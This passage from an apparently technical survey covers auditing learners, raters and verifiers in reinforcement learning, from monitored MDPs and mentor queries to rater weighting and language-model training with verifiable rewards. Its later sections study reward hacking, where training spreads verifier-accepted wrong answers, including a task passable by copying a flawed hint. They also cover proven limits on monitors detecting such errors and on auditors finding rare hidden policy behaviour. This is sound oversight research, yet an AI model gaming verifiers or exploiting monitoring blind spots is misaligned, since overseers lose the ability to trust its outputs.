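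Schulze and Evans treat the learner's beliefs as part of the state, so a query changes the state by changing the beliefs. In principle, ordinary planning then gives the best query strategy. They first tried BAMCP, an existing algorithm that searches a tree of simulated futures, but it queried far too little. It estimated the value of distant futures with a simple learner trained only on real observed rewards. That learner ignored simulated query results, so queries looked worthless, and without queries it had no real rewards to learn from.

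The paper's version, BAMCP++, lets the simple learner train inside each simulation and averages several simulations to estimate a query's value. The paper reports near-optimal results on small bandits and Markov decision processes. On larger random ones, BAMCP++ outperformed a standard learner equipped with query heuristics, but the paper also describes obstacles to scaling it up. The method is likely to keep requiring a lot of computation, because each simulation must include enough later rounds for the information from a query to become useful.

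### Rewards that no audit can reach

Active reinforcement learning assumes that a learner can always see the reward for its current step by accepting a penalty. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a household robot's owner is sometimes out and the home's sensors cover only some rooms. A separate process, the *monitor*, determines whether the robot sees its reward. The monitor has its own states, such as whether a sensor is on, and the robot may be able to change them.

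*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which the learner must go to a button and press it to switch monitoring on, and then loses reward for as long as monitoring stays on. Once the learner knows the rewards, the best policy is to go to the rewarding cell without touching the button. The learner still earns the reward there, although it doesn't see it.

A missing reward is different from a reward of zero. Spilling water is bad even if the floor dries before the owner comes home. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated plant-watering robot that earned 1 for watering a dry plant and could use monitoring to see its reward, at a penalty of 0.2. A learner that recorded missing rewards as zero kept using monitoring, because watering a dry plant seemed worth 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without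 it. A learner that predicted the missing rewards from those it had seen soon stopped using monitoring.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a monitored process *solvable* if some policy is best under every reward function that the learner cannot rule out. It is *unsolvable* if no such policy exists, and *hopeless* if every policy is best under some remaining reward function. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, more strictly call a process unsolvable if even one reward can never be observed. The first definition is closer to what low regret requires, since an unobservable reward in an unavoidable state does not raise regret.

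Kazemipour and colleagues prove a guarantee that also holds in unsolvable processes. Their learner assumes that every reward it can never observe has the lowest possible value, and looks for the best policy under that assumption. In their example, one path leads to gold, one to a snake, and one to an outcome the learner can never observe. That outcome could be a treasure worth more than the gold, but it could also be another snake, so the learner takes the gold.

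With high probability, in all but a limited number of rounds, the learner's policy comes within any chosen margin of the best policy for this worst case. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If the monitor shows rewards 5% of the time instead of always, the limit is 20 times as high. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove a lower bound for a simpler bandit problem, which shows that this dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable.

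The guarantee covers worst-case reward, but regret can still grow linearly. In one of the test tasks, gold is worth 0.1, a treasure 1 and a snake −10. If the hidden path in the example led to a treasure, a learner that always took the gold would incur a regret of 0.9 in every episode. A learner minimising worst-case regret would instead take the hidden path about 8% of the time, which limits its expected regret to about 0.83 per episode whether the path leads to a treasure or a snake. Few people would want a household robot to take that gamble, so the more pessimistic criterion of worst-case reward is easier to defend when the bad outcome is severe.

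A pessimistic learner may avoid a reward that it could have observed with more effort. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate two kinds of episode. In *observe* episodes, the learner seeks out actions whose rewards it has never seen. In *optimise* episodes, it follows the best policy under its pessimistic assumption. Failing to see a reward doesn't prove that it is unobservable. Even if each attempt had a 4.5% chance of revealing the reward, 100 attempts in a row would all fail 1% of the time. The learner gives an action less priority as failed attempts accumulate, but never rules it out.

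The learner found the worst-case policy even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time it was on. Giving the learner a description of the monitor in advance reduced the number of steps by 30% on average. Across 48 benchmarks, the learner did better than an earlier algorithm in 43 and about equally well in the other five. In the task with hidden rewards, however, those rewards were −10, the lowest possible value, so the pessimistic assumption was correct by design.

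### Carrying rewards over to unmonitored states

A learner can do better than the worst case if unmonitored states resemble monitored ones. In another test by Mohammedalamen and Bowling, the robot received rewards only in the left half of a room. It learned to water plants properly in both halves, although those rewards did not rule out a reward function under which watering on the right was bad. It succeeded because its neural network had a built-in assumption that similar-looking plants have similar rewards.

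The researchers then put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one carried a penalty of 1. The robot had never seen a cactus with a visible reward, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. Its average squared prediction error was over two billion times as high for unmonitored rewards as for monitored ones, mainly because the error on monitored rewards was almost zero. Auditing more plants on the left would not have revealed the penalty.

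As a remedy, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The most cautious policy repeatedly sampled ten models and optimised for the most pessimistic one. It watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about a fifth as often as the ordinary learner, and still watered familiar plants. This helps when the models disagree about unfamiliar objects. If all 500 predicted the same wrong reward for cacti, choosing the most pessimistic model would not make the policy more cautious.

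### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Low regret is a poor target when one mistake can end the run. A learner with regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds is doing well by the usual standard, since its regret averages only 0.01 per round. But if each unit of regret is a fatal accident, the run ends at the first one.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) defines the payoff of an action as the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round. The product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. The learner never sees payoffs, but it can ask a mentor what to do in the current situation. It then takes the mentor's action, so asking also prevents a mistake in that round. Regret compares the learner with the mentor, and total regret has to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

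To learn anything about situations in which it didn't ask, the learner needs a transfer assumption. Plaut and colleagues call theirs *local generalization*. Let x and x′ be two situations, described by lists of numbers. Using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x may lower the payoff by at most

L · (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. If a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably safe to ignore too.

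Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, worst-case regret grows without limit and the probability of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. A learner must therefore keep asking in a fixed share of rounds to avoid near-certain catastrophe in the worst case.

The proof uses the same idea as the 100 topics. Situations are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the proof divides this range into sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and a separate coin toss decides which. Both actions are safe at the boundaries, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating the transfer assumption. With Q questions, the proof uses about √(QT) sections, which is far more than Q, so the learner never asks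 a question in most sections. In those sections it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time.

With L = 1, a wrong guess adds on average a risk of 1/(4√(QT)), and there are about T/2 wrong guesses. If the learner asks T^(2/3) questions, the rough numbers are:

| Rounds T | Questions | Share of rounds | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1% | 29% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.1% | 2% |
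| 1 trillion | 100 million | 0.01% | 0.0004% |

Each wrong guess is nearly harmless, but there are so many that their risks add up.

The positive result limits how complicated the mentor can be, because the learner must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's policy and is learnable in the ordinary sense. It is sufficient for the class to have a finite *VC dimension* and for the situations to be somewhat random, so that an adversary can't place them exactly. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations in which the class can produce every combination of two actions. For example, "ignore every spot below some size, and treat the rest" has a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off would ignore a large spot but treat a small one. If an adversary can place the situations exactly, a finite *Littlestone dimension* is sufficient. This stricter measure is based on how many mistakes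 an adversary can force by choosing situations one at a time, and it is infinite for the spot-size example.

Under either condition, total regret and the share of rounds with questions both go to zero. The algorithm has two parts:

1. It gives each policy in the class a weight, and usually follows a policy chosen at random by weight. It also asks the mentor at random and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer.
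2. Before taking an action, it checks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks.

The first part limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits how dangerous each one can be, because the mentor has approved the same action in a nearby situation. The algorithm doesn't need to know L, but it needs a similarity measure for which the transfer assumption holds. In the cactus example, this kind of check could have prompted a question if the similarity measure placed a cactus far enough from a plant. Plaut and colleagues prove that without the transfer assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for simple mentors and random situations.

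The rates are slow when situations have many features. With n features, the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring other factors. Over a million rounds, this means asking in 10% of rounds with one feature and 72% with ten. With ten features, the share would not fall to 10% until 10^42 rounds. The theorem shows that questions can eventually become rare, but a real system would need to describe its situations with far fewer features to benefit.

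Regret in this theorem also compares the learner with the mentor only in situations the learner meets. Suppose the learner takes a harmless-looking road into a region where even the mentor is often unsafe. Its regret there could be zero, even though the mentor would never have taken that road. The transfer assumption helps only if the payoff for taking the road includes the later danger.

### Searching a finished policy for rare behaviour

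An auditor may also have to check a policy after training is over. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, ask how many states the auditor must query to identify which of many high-scoring policies it is checking. Each query shows what the policy would do in one state, without the auditor having to reach that state.

In the main example, a starting state leads at random to one of M branches. There are M candidate policies, and each takes an unusual action on one branch and behaves like the others everywhere else. All earn the maximum reward. A query on a branch either reveals the unusual action or rules out one candidate. After n queries, the auditor has found the right policy with probability n/M and otherwise must guess among the rest, so the chance of success is at most (n + 1)/M. With 1,024 branches, a 90% chance of success takes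 at least 921 queries.

The number of queries here is proportional to the number of branches. It is exponential in what Shihab and colleagues call *capacity*, the base-2 logarithm of the number of clearly different behaviours among the near-optimal policies. With 1,024 such behaviours, the capacity is 10 bits.

A large number of good policies is not enough to make auditing hard, so the result needs two further conditions. The candidates must differ substantially in how often they take each action in each state, and these differences must be *sparse*, meaning that a query in any one state can separate only a few candidates from the rest. For example, an 8 × 8 grid has 3,432 shortest paths between opposite corners, but the auditor can identify the policy's path with 14 queries by following it step by step. The differences here are not sparse, since the first query alone eliminates half of the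 paths.

If the policy acts at random and each query shows only one sampled action, the auditor needs many more queries. Suppose a policy might behave unusually in 64 places, and in one of them the probability of an action changes from 50% to 52%. Detecting this change takes on the order of 160,000 samples, ignoring constant factors.

The designer can remove this difficulty by using a trusted reference policy during training. Shihab and colleagues subtract from each policy's score a penalty proportional to how much its behaviour differs from that of an optimal reference policy. If the penalty is large enough, every near-optimal policy is so close to the reference that the auditor has nothing left to distinguish at the chosen level of detail. In a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest paths, a penalty of 0.01 left all 252 paths, 0.02 left 16, and 0.1 left only the reference path.

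This works only if the reference is safe and the training produced a policy that does well under the penalised score. An auditor who receives a policy from someone else can't assume that. In the branch example, checking whether the policy matches a reference that never takes the unusual action still requires searching the branches one by one.

All the policies in that example have zero regret on the stated reward, so the result doesn't raise the number of audits needed to keep that regret low. The search matters if the stated reward omits a harm that the unusual action causes. A minor harm on one of 1,024 branches has little effect on the average when the learner visits all branches equally often, but an irreversible harm could justify checking every branch.

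## Auditing the raters instead of the answers

When a problem has many actions, states or topics, auditing each one separately takes many audits. If the same people rate all the actions, states or topics, the designer can use the audits to find out which raters are reliable, and then rely on those raters for everything else.

Suppose an assistant answers in 100 styles and ten raters judge every answer. One rater judges 95% of answers correctly, and the others each judge 60% correctly. Auditing one answer tests all ten raters at once, because it shows which of them judged it correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 110 audits are enough to find the reliable rater with at most a 1% chance of error. If the best style leads every other by 40 percentage points, the same inequality gives about 115 audits per style to find it by auditing the styles directly, or about 11,500 in all. With 1,000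 styles, that total rises to about 144,000, but finding the reliable rater still takes only about 110.

Adding raters requires few extra audits as long as they all rate the audited answers. With 1,000 raters, about 190 audits are enough. *Algorithmic Contract Design for Crowdsourced Ranking* (2023) proves a similar result for raters who compare pairs of items. The number of verified comparisons needed to expose every bad rater grows with the logarithm of the number of raters. For example, if 1,000 bad raters guess on every comparison, each has a 1 in 262,144 chance of passing 18 checks, so the checks expose all of them with a probability above 99.5%. If each rater sees different answers, each audit tests only one rater, and the number of audits needed grows in proportion to the number of raters.

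The saving depends on raters being as reliable on the unaudited answers as on the audited ones. A rater who is right about 95% of all answers could still be wrong about every answer in five of the 100 styles, and the best style could be one of those five.

### Checking raters against a few known facts

Ghasemi and Crowley turn this idea into a learning algorithm called *Epistemic Source Alignment* (ESA). It assumes that the learner can occasionally compare the raters' reports with something that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as a safety limit or a physical constant. The algorithm works as follows:

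1. Give each of the M raters a weight of 1/M.
2. In every round, take an action and collect a reward report from each rater.
3. With probability p, also make a check, which returns a value z for the reward of that action.
4. After a check, calculate each rater's loss, |report − z|, and multiply the rater's weight by exp(−η · loss). Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. (The setting η controls how fast trust changes.)
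5. In every round, average the reports using the current weights and train on the result.

The learner never trains on z itself, only on the weighted reports.

Suppose two of ten raters are truthful and eight are biased. In every check, the biased reports are off by 1 and the truthful ones are exact. With η = 0.5, each check multiplies the weight of a biased rater by 0.61 before rescaling. If the learner makes a check in 10% of rounds, the weights develop like this:

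| Checks | Rounds, on average | Combined weight of the biased raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 10 | 71% |
| 3 | 30 | 47% |
| 5 | 50 | 25% |
| 12 | 120 | 1% |

In general, let γ be the margin by which the average loss of every biased rater exceeds that of every truthful one. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that after n checks the combined weight of the biased raters is at most

(number biased / number truthful) · exp(−ηγn).

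They write t for time where this formula has n, the number of checks. The weights change only when the learner makes a check, so the time in rounds is n/p, which is ten times the number of checks in this example. The size of the biased majority has little effect on the number of checks needed. If 99% of the raters were biased, reducing their weight to 1% would take 19 checks instead of 12.

The bound assumes each rater's loss always equals its average, so it is too optimistic when errors are rare and large. If the biased raters are off by 10 in one check out of ten and exact otherwise, γ is still 1. But there is a 28% chance that the first 12 checks find no errors and the weights don't change. It takes 44 checks to bring this chance below 1%.

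Forecasters in label-efficient prediction can use the same kind of weight update to decide which experts to follow. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) simulates this with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds. In the simulation, the forecaster requests far fewer outcomes than one that sees them all, and its regret is only slightly higher.

### Tests with a dishonest majority

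Ghasemi and Crowley first tested ESA in a 10 × 10 grid, where the true reward is 20 for reaching a goal, −50 for stepping into lava, and −0.1 for entering a cell that contains "candy". However, 80% of the raters report a reward of 10 for candy and only −1 for lava. Averaging all the reports gives about 8 for candy and −11 for lava, while the median matches the majority's reports. Learners that used the mean or the median settled on the candy, but ESA recovered a policy that avoided the lava and headed for the goal.

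The biased raters are off by 49 in lava, so a single check there reduces their weight to almost nothing. But the learner has to be in the lava for that check, and since each visit has a 10% chance of being checked, it needs ten visits on average. Those visits are harmless in a simulation, but in a real system it would be better to test the raters on recorded examples of dangerous behaviour.

The next test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward mainly for moving forward. Eight of ten raters penalised any movement. A learner that averaged the raters' reports learned to stand still, whereas ESA learned to hop roughly as well as a learner trained on the true reward. The paper describes the check as a test of whether the robot moves when it applies effort, but its list of settings gives the check as the true reward. If the list is right, the learner received about 5,000 true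 rewards over 50,000 steps, which is much more information than a few safety rules would provide.

The last test was a bandit with ten actions, ten raters and 5,000 rounds. Ghasemi and Crowley varied the share of biased raters and compared ESA with the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates reliability from agreement between raters:

| Biased raters | Dawid–Skene | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Low regret | Slightly higher regret |
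| 20% | Low regret | Low regret |
| 40% | Regret starts to rise | Low regret |
| 60% and 80% | Linear regret | Sublinear regret |
| 100% | Fails | Fails |

Dawid–Skene fails once biased raters are in the majority because it assumes that the majority is right. A learner that imitated the majority also did badly, with a reward of about 0.94 compared with 2.13 for ESA.

These results would be more convincing if Ghasemi and Crowley had also tested a learner that uses only the checks. Without that comparison, the experiments do not show how much the raters contribute. At a check probability of 10%, the bandit learner makes about 500 checks, or 50 per action if it spreads them evenly. If each check reveals the true reward plus some noise, these checks may be enough to find the best action without any raters.

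ESA rescales the raters' weights to add up to 1 after every check, so they cannot all fall to zero. Its behaviour with 100% biased raters has been described as fail-safe on the mistaken assumption that they do. If all ten raters are equally wrong, each keeps a weight of one tenth and the learner follows the plain average of their reports. If one is slightly less wrong than the others, that rater eventually gets all the weight. A designer who wants a warning that all the raters are biased should therefore monitor their losses as well as their weights.

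Choosing among raters fails here because none of them is truthful. The audit-corrected estimate does not need a truthful rater, because it measures the bias and subtracts it. It would still work in the bandit if the audits were unbiased and covered every action, not just the raters.

### Relying on raters where no check reaches

The grid experiment depends on transferring trust from one kind of case to another. A safety constraint checks the raters' reports about lava, but nothing checks their reports about candy. The learner stops believing the candy reports because the same raters lied about lava. Raters who told the truth about lava and lied only about candy would keep all their weight.

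Suppose two groups of raters agree on everything the learner can check but disagree about which of two unchecked actions is better. The reports and checks are the same whichever group is right, so by the two-world argument, no way of weighting the raters avoids linear regret. Ghasemi and Crowley exclude this case by assuming that truthful raters have lower losses on the checks by some margin. In their theory of strategic raters, they also assume that z is an unbiased estimate of the true reward. A rule about lava cannot satisfy that assumption in the rest of the grid.

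Auditing randomly chosen answers closes this gap, because any answer might be audited and a rater cannot confine lies to the answers that are safe from audit. However, this requires someone who can judge any answer, and a short list of verifiable facts covers only the easy part of the problem.

Crowdsourcing companies face the same difficulty with *gold questions*, which have known answers and are mixed in with the ordinary ones. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from work on numerical estimates that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or about 32 for 1,000 labels. Even a few gold questions can help a lot if they are representative. In a simulation with 31 workers, 1,000 items and ten gold questions, *Cheaper and Better* (2015) found that fewer than ten selected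 workers gave better results than spending the whole budget on more workers. But when questions from a small gold pool repeat, workers recognise and flag them, and can then answer those carefully and guess on the rest.

A designer can also find a reliable minority without preparing questions in advance. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, assume that at least a share α of the raters are reliable and that the others may collude in any way. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are good, so they form a large cluster. At most 1/α separate clusters can be that large, or five if α is 20%. The designer then rates some items personally and chooses the raters who agree with those ratings.

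The manager's work does not grow with the number of raters or items. Selecting the best 10% of items, with an average quality within 0.1 of the best possible, takes on the order of 1,000 ratings by the manager, ignoring constants and logarithms. The formula gives a far larger number for each rater, about 12.5 million ratings before constants when α = 20% and there are as many raters as items, so the theorem is mainly a proof that the approach can work. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the bound on ratings per rater can probably be improved.

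They also explain why the manager has to rate something. When reliable raters are in the minority, dishonest ones could copy their pattern of ratings with the items shuffled. The two groups would then look equally consistent, and only an outside judgment could show which was right. The manager rates last so that the dishonest raters cannot adapt their own ratings in response.

*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) also allows a dishonest majority. Its method gradually removes suspicious raters, and it can remove some good raters by mistake, as long as it removes a larger fraction of the dishonest ones.

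Noise in the checks limits how small a bias ESA is guaranteed to detect. Let σ be the average size of the error in z, so that a truthful rater has an average loss of σ. A rater whose reports are off by δ on average has a loss of at least δ − σ. This rater can match truthful raters only if its loss is at most σ, so δ can be at most 2σ. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that raters who stay below this limit are no longer effectively adversarial, but whether this is true depends on the gap between actions. If σ is 0.1, a rater could overrate one style by 0.2 and underrate another by 0.2 without exceeding the limit, which is enough to reverse any gap below 0.4.

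Raters with biases below the limit may still lose weight, but slowly. If the errors in z follow a normal distribution with σ = 0.1, a constant bias of 0.05 adds about 0.008 to a rater's average loss. Reducing such raters' share of the weight from 80% to 1% takes about 1,500 checks at η = 0.5.

The absolute loss can even be lower for a rater who ranks the styles wrongly than for a truthful one. Suppose each check returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and raters report the probability that an answer is correct. Answers in style A are correct 60% of the time and those in style B 90%, and the learner checks both styles equally often. A truthful rater reports 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, and has an average loss of 0.33. Another rater reports 1 for A and 0.95 for B, which puts them in the wrong order, but has an average loss of only 0.27. ESA would therefore come to rely on the second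 rater. The absolute loss is smallest when the report equals the median result, which is 1 for both styles. Squared loss would solve the problem because it is smallest when the report equals the average result.

ESA can also keep giving a high weight to a rater that has become unreliable, because it bases the weights on all past losses. If a good rater and a bad one swap reliability after 100 checks, it takes another 100 checks for their weights to become equal. At a check probability of 10%, that is about 1,000 rounds.

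### Raters who expect to be audited

So far, audits have measured how reliable raters are, but they can also change what raters do. When Ghasemi and Crowley let biased raters adjust their reports to regain weight, the bias fell to nearly zero. This works only if the raters care about their influence and expect more checks.

Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, analyse this kind of incentive when K people compete for a resource, such as shared computing time, in each of T rounds. Each person privately knows how much the resource is worth to them that round, from 0 to 1, and reports a number. The planner gives the resource to one person and can then audit the winner to learn the true value, but cannot charge money or take the resource back. Regret is the total value lost compared with always choosing the person who would benefit most. The same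 problem would arise if several teams rated their own answers and each wanted its answer chosen.

In the simplest mechanism, the person with the highest report wins, the planner audits the winner with a fixed probability p, and anyone caught lying is permanently excluded. A person who exaggerates gains at most 1 in the current round but loses all future gains with probability p. People who expect to gain more than 1/p in later rounds therefore tell the truth. Others may lie, but they expect little gain from later rounds, and Dai and colleagues show that regret with K people is at most K(K − 1)/p. For five people, a million rounds and p = 1%, regret is at most 2,000, with about 10,000 audits.

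A fixed rate wastes audits early on, when everyone has a lot to lose. If the planner knew each person's average gain per round, μ, it could audit the winner in round t with probability

1 / ((T − t) · μ),

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. Suppose five people each win a fifth of the rounds and value the resource at 0.8 on average when they win, so μ is 0.16. The audit probability is then about 1 in 160,000 at the start and 1 in 160 with 1,000 rounds left, and the planner audits every one of the last six rounds. This takes only about 80 audits in a million rounds.

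In practice the planner does not know μ. In *AdaAudit*, the mechanism of Dai and colleagues, the planner estimates how often each person wins and asks everyone whether the estimate is wrong. A person whose estimate is too low will face too many audits and has a reason to object, while the others have a reason to object if it is too high, because that person will then face too few. This assumes that the participants know how the others' values are distributed, even though the planner does not.

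AdaAudit has a regret of at most K² and needs on the order of K³ · log T/v audits, where v is a positive lower bound on at least one person's value. In the example, with v = 0.5 and accurate estimates, the formula gives about 8,200 audits, plus those needed for the estimates. The regret is at most 25, while a fixed audit rate with the same number of audits only guarantees a regret of at most about 2,400. But AdaAudit's guarantee covers only one *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Other equilibria might have higher regret, and the fixed-rate guarantee covers all of them.

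Some auditing is unavoidable in this setting. Dai and colleagues give an example in which regret is at least of order √(T/log T) if the expected number of audits is below a certain constant, even when the planner knows all the distributions. They leave open whether a larger constant number of audits could keep regret from growing with T.

Random mistakes in the audits do more damage than limited cheating. If every winner can shift the audit result by up to a fixed amount, everyone exaggerates by that amount and the ranking of reports stays the same, so the guarantees do not change. But if an audit is wrong with probability ε, it can exclude an honest person permanently. The regret bound then gains a term of order ε · (K³/v) · T log T. To keep this near √T over a million rounds, the error rate must be about 0.1% or lower.

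Exclusion is also a weak threat near the end, when people have little left to lose. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study audits with direct penalties, mainly for claims to benefits or credit. The same model can describe raters. Suppose a company pays 2 for a specialist's rating and 1 for anyone else's, and half of its 1,000 raters are specialists. Someone who falsely claims to be a specialist loses 4 if an audit reveals it. At an audit probability p, a false claim is worth 2 − 4p on average and an honest one is worth 1, so honesty pays when p is above 25%. In general, deterring a false claim takes an audit probability of at least

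(payment for the claim − payment for telling the truth) / penalty.

Increasing the penalty from 4 to 40 therefore lowers the required audit rate to 2.5%. If only the 500 specialists claim to be specialists, the number of audits falls from about 125 to about 13. Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties never make the designer worse off in their model, because the designer can reduce the audit rate in proportion. People then face the same expected penalty and behave as before, but the audits cost less.

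The guarantee covers the worst equilibrium, so borderline audit rates are risky. At the threshold of exactly 25%, a non-specialist gains nothing by telling the truth, so the company has to allow for everyone lying. With the values assigned to correct and false claims, the company's net benefit per person drops from almost 1.9 just above the threshold to 0.25 at the threshold.

A fixed audit budget can also be large enough to deter lying if everyone is honest but too small if everyone lies. Suppose the company can make 200 audits and the penalty is 4. If only specialists claim to be specialists, each claim has a 40% chance of being audited, and lying is not worthwhile. If all 1,000 raters make the claim, the chance drops to 20%, and lying becomes worthwhile. Both patterns are equilibria. Das and colleagues show that ruling out the one where everyone claims to be a specialist takes a budget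 of more than 250 audits, or more than 25 if the penalty is 40.

They also consider the case where the designer does not know how many people of each type there are and the mix may change every round. Behaviour changes only at certain audit rates, which depend on the payments and penalties but not on the mix. The designer can therefore treat rates just above and below these thresholds as the actions in a bandit problem. For n people, m types and T rounds, the regret relative to the best fixed audit rates is of order n · √(T · m² · log m). It counts audit costs and penalties as well as the effects of false claims.

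Very high penalties are less attractive if audits can be wrong. If an audit wrongly finds against 1% of the honest specialists it examines, the expected loss per honest specialist is 0.01 whether the penalty is 4 or 40, because the audit rate falls as the penalty rises. But with the higher penalty, fewer people are wrongly penalized and each of them loses ten times as much.

*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes schemes that base workers' pay on their answers to gold questions hidden at random among the others. The payment formula rewards workers most only if they make enough effort and report their answers truthfully. In one version, workers can skip questions they are unsure about. Each skipped gold question lowers their pay, while each correct answer to one multiplies it by a fixed factor.

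Incentives cannot remove errors that raters do not know they are making. A rater who believes a fluent wrong answer will approve it whatever the penalty, unless the threat of an audit makes them check more carefully. Raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments worked under a time limit, so better pay for accuracy might not have helped them much. The designer still needs enough audits to measure the bias from such errors.

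## Verifier errors and audits in language-model training

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human raters with a verifier, which checks a response's final answer or runs its code against tests. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the verifier's score is the reward, and training makes passing responses more likely. A verifier costs little to run and applies the same rule every time. But code can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out, and training then reinforces the faulty code just as it would correct code.

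In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) divide a model's responses into correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. The average reward is 0.6 if 40% of responses are correct and 20% are accepted errors, but also if 10% are correct and 50% are accepted errors.

### When accepted errors spread

Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which is one third in the first case above and five sixths in the second. Moya and colleagues treat training as continuously moving the model's parameters in the direction that raises acceptance fastest, and ask when q grows.

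For each group of responses, let s be the gradient of the group's log-probability, which is the direction in which the group becomes more likely fastest. Writing G for correct responses, H for accepted errors and N for rejected responses, q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term, *leakage*, is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. The second term, the *hack bias*, is never negative. For fixed gradients it grows with q, because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to how often the model produces them. Negative leakage works against the hack bias and can outweigh it.

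In the simplest case, the model answers one question, with one response of each kind and a separate parameter for each response. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so q grows if it is above one half. A model that starts with 30% correct responses and 20% accepted errors shifts towards the correct responses, but if the two numbers are exchanged, it shifts towards the errors. Real models share parameters between responses, so the threshold can be anywhere and can move during training.

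Correctness can still rise while q grows if acceptance rises fast enough. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 30%, correctness rises from 48% to 56%. If q instead rises to 50%, correctness falls to 40%. A developer who watches only the reward sees the same improvement in both cases.

Moya and colleagues simulated a bandit problem in which the leakage starts at −1 and the hack bias at 4q. At q = 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, and at 50% it fell throughout. With q fixed at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected responses could make correctness fall early, late or not at all.

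### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what a monitor can do with the training record, which contains every prompt, response and pass mark, and even the model's parameters and gradients. The record is the same whichever accepted responses are labelled correct or wrong, so a developer cannot tell from it alone whether any of them are wrong.

- **Detection.** The record has the same distribution whether all accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. A monitor therefore raises the alarm as often when there are no accepted errors as when there are some.
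- **Identification.** Suppose the developer knows that some accepted responses are wrong. Exchanging "correct" and "wrong" among the accepted responses leaves the record unchanged, so for any accepted response, a monitor's verdict is wrong at least half the time under one of the two labellings.
- **Selective reduction.** A useful correction would make accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely. After the exchange, the same correction does the opposite, so no method that uses only the record can guarantee this under both labellings.

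The exchange applies the two-world argument to individual responses. The model's rates of correct responses under the two labellings add up to its acceptance rate, so even a model that passes every check is correct at most half the time under one of them.

Common safeguards that use only the model and the verifier have the same limitation. One penalises the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. If this divergence is at most 0.02, the probability of an accepted error can rise or fall by at most 10 percentage points. If the starting model already makes many accepted errors, the penalty can preserve them.

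Like the earlier limits, these results rule out guarantees but not every monitor. Moya and colleagues say that knowledge from outside the record can remove the obstacle.

### Using audits to correct the update

The obvious use of audits is to push the model away from the accepted errors that they find, but correct responses depend on the same parameters and may become less likely too. *Projected audit correction* tries to avoid this:

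1. Calculate the direction that raises acceptance fastest.
2. Calculate the direction that raises the probability of the audited errors fastest.
3. Remove from the second direction whatever lies along the first.
4. Subtract a multiple λ of the remainder from the ordinary update.

After step 3, the correction no longer affects how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Every accepted response is either correct or an accepted error, so any probability that the correction takes from the errors goes to correct responses. (If the verifier also rejected some correct responses, these could become less likely, and total correctness could fall.)

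Theorem 5.1 of Moya and colleagues gives the conditions under which this works. Its coverage assumption is that the model never has a positive probability of producing an accepted error outside the audited set. If the correction is also stronger than the verifier's push towards errors, accepted errors become less likely and correct responses more likely. Over a period of training, the theorem bounds q by

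q(t) ≤ q(0) · exp(−λκt) + (D/4λκ) · (1 − exp(−λκt)),

where D limits the verifier's push towards errors and κ measures how effectively the correction acts on them. With D = 0.4 and λκ = 2, the bound falls towards 5%. Doubling λ would halve that figure if D and κ stayed the same.

The coverage assumption is very strong. A designer who had a label for every accepted error the model might produce could put those labels into the reward. Moya and colleagues point out that partial audits can also work if the errors they find point in roughly the same direction as the rest. If audits can reach every accepted response, the weights from the audit-corrected estimate give the right direction on average. Any single batch can still give a bad direction, which the theorem does not cover.

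### The digit task

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model using a task in which the model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule. The verifier checks only the last two of the twelve resulting digits. Every prompt includes a hint with a mistake in the first ten digits but the correct last two, so the model can pass the verifier by copying the hint.

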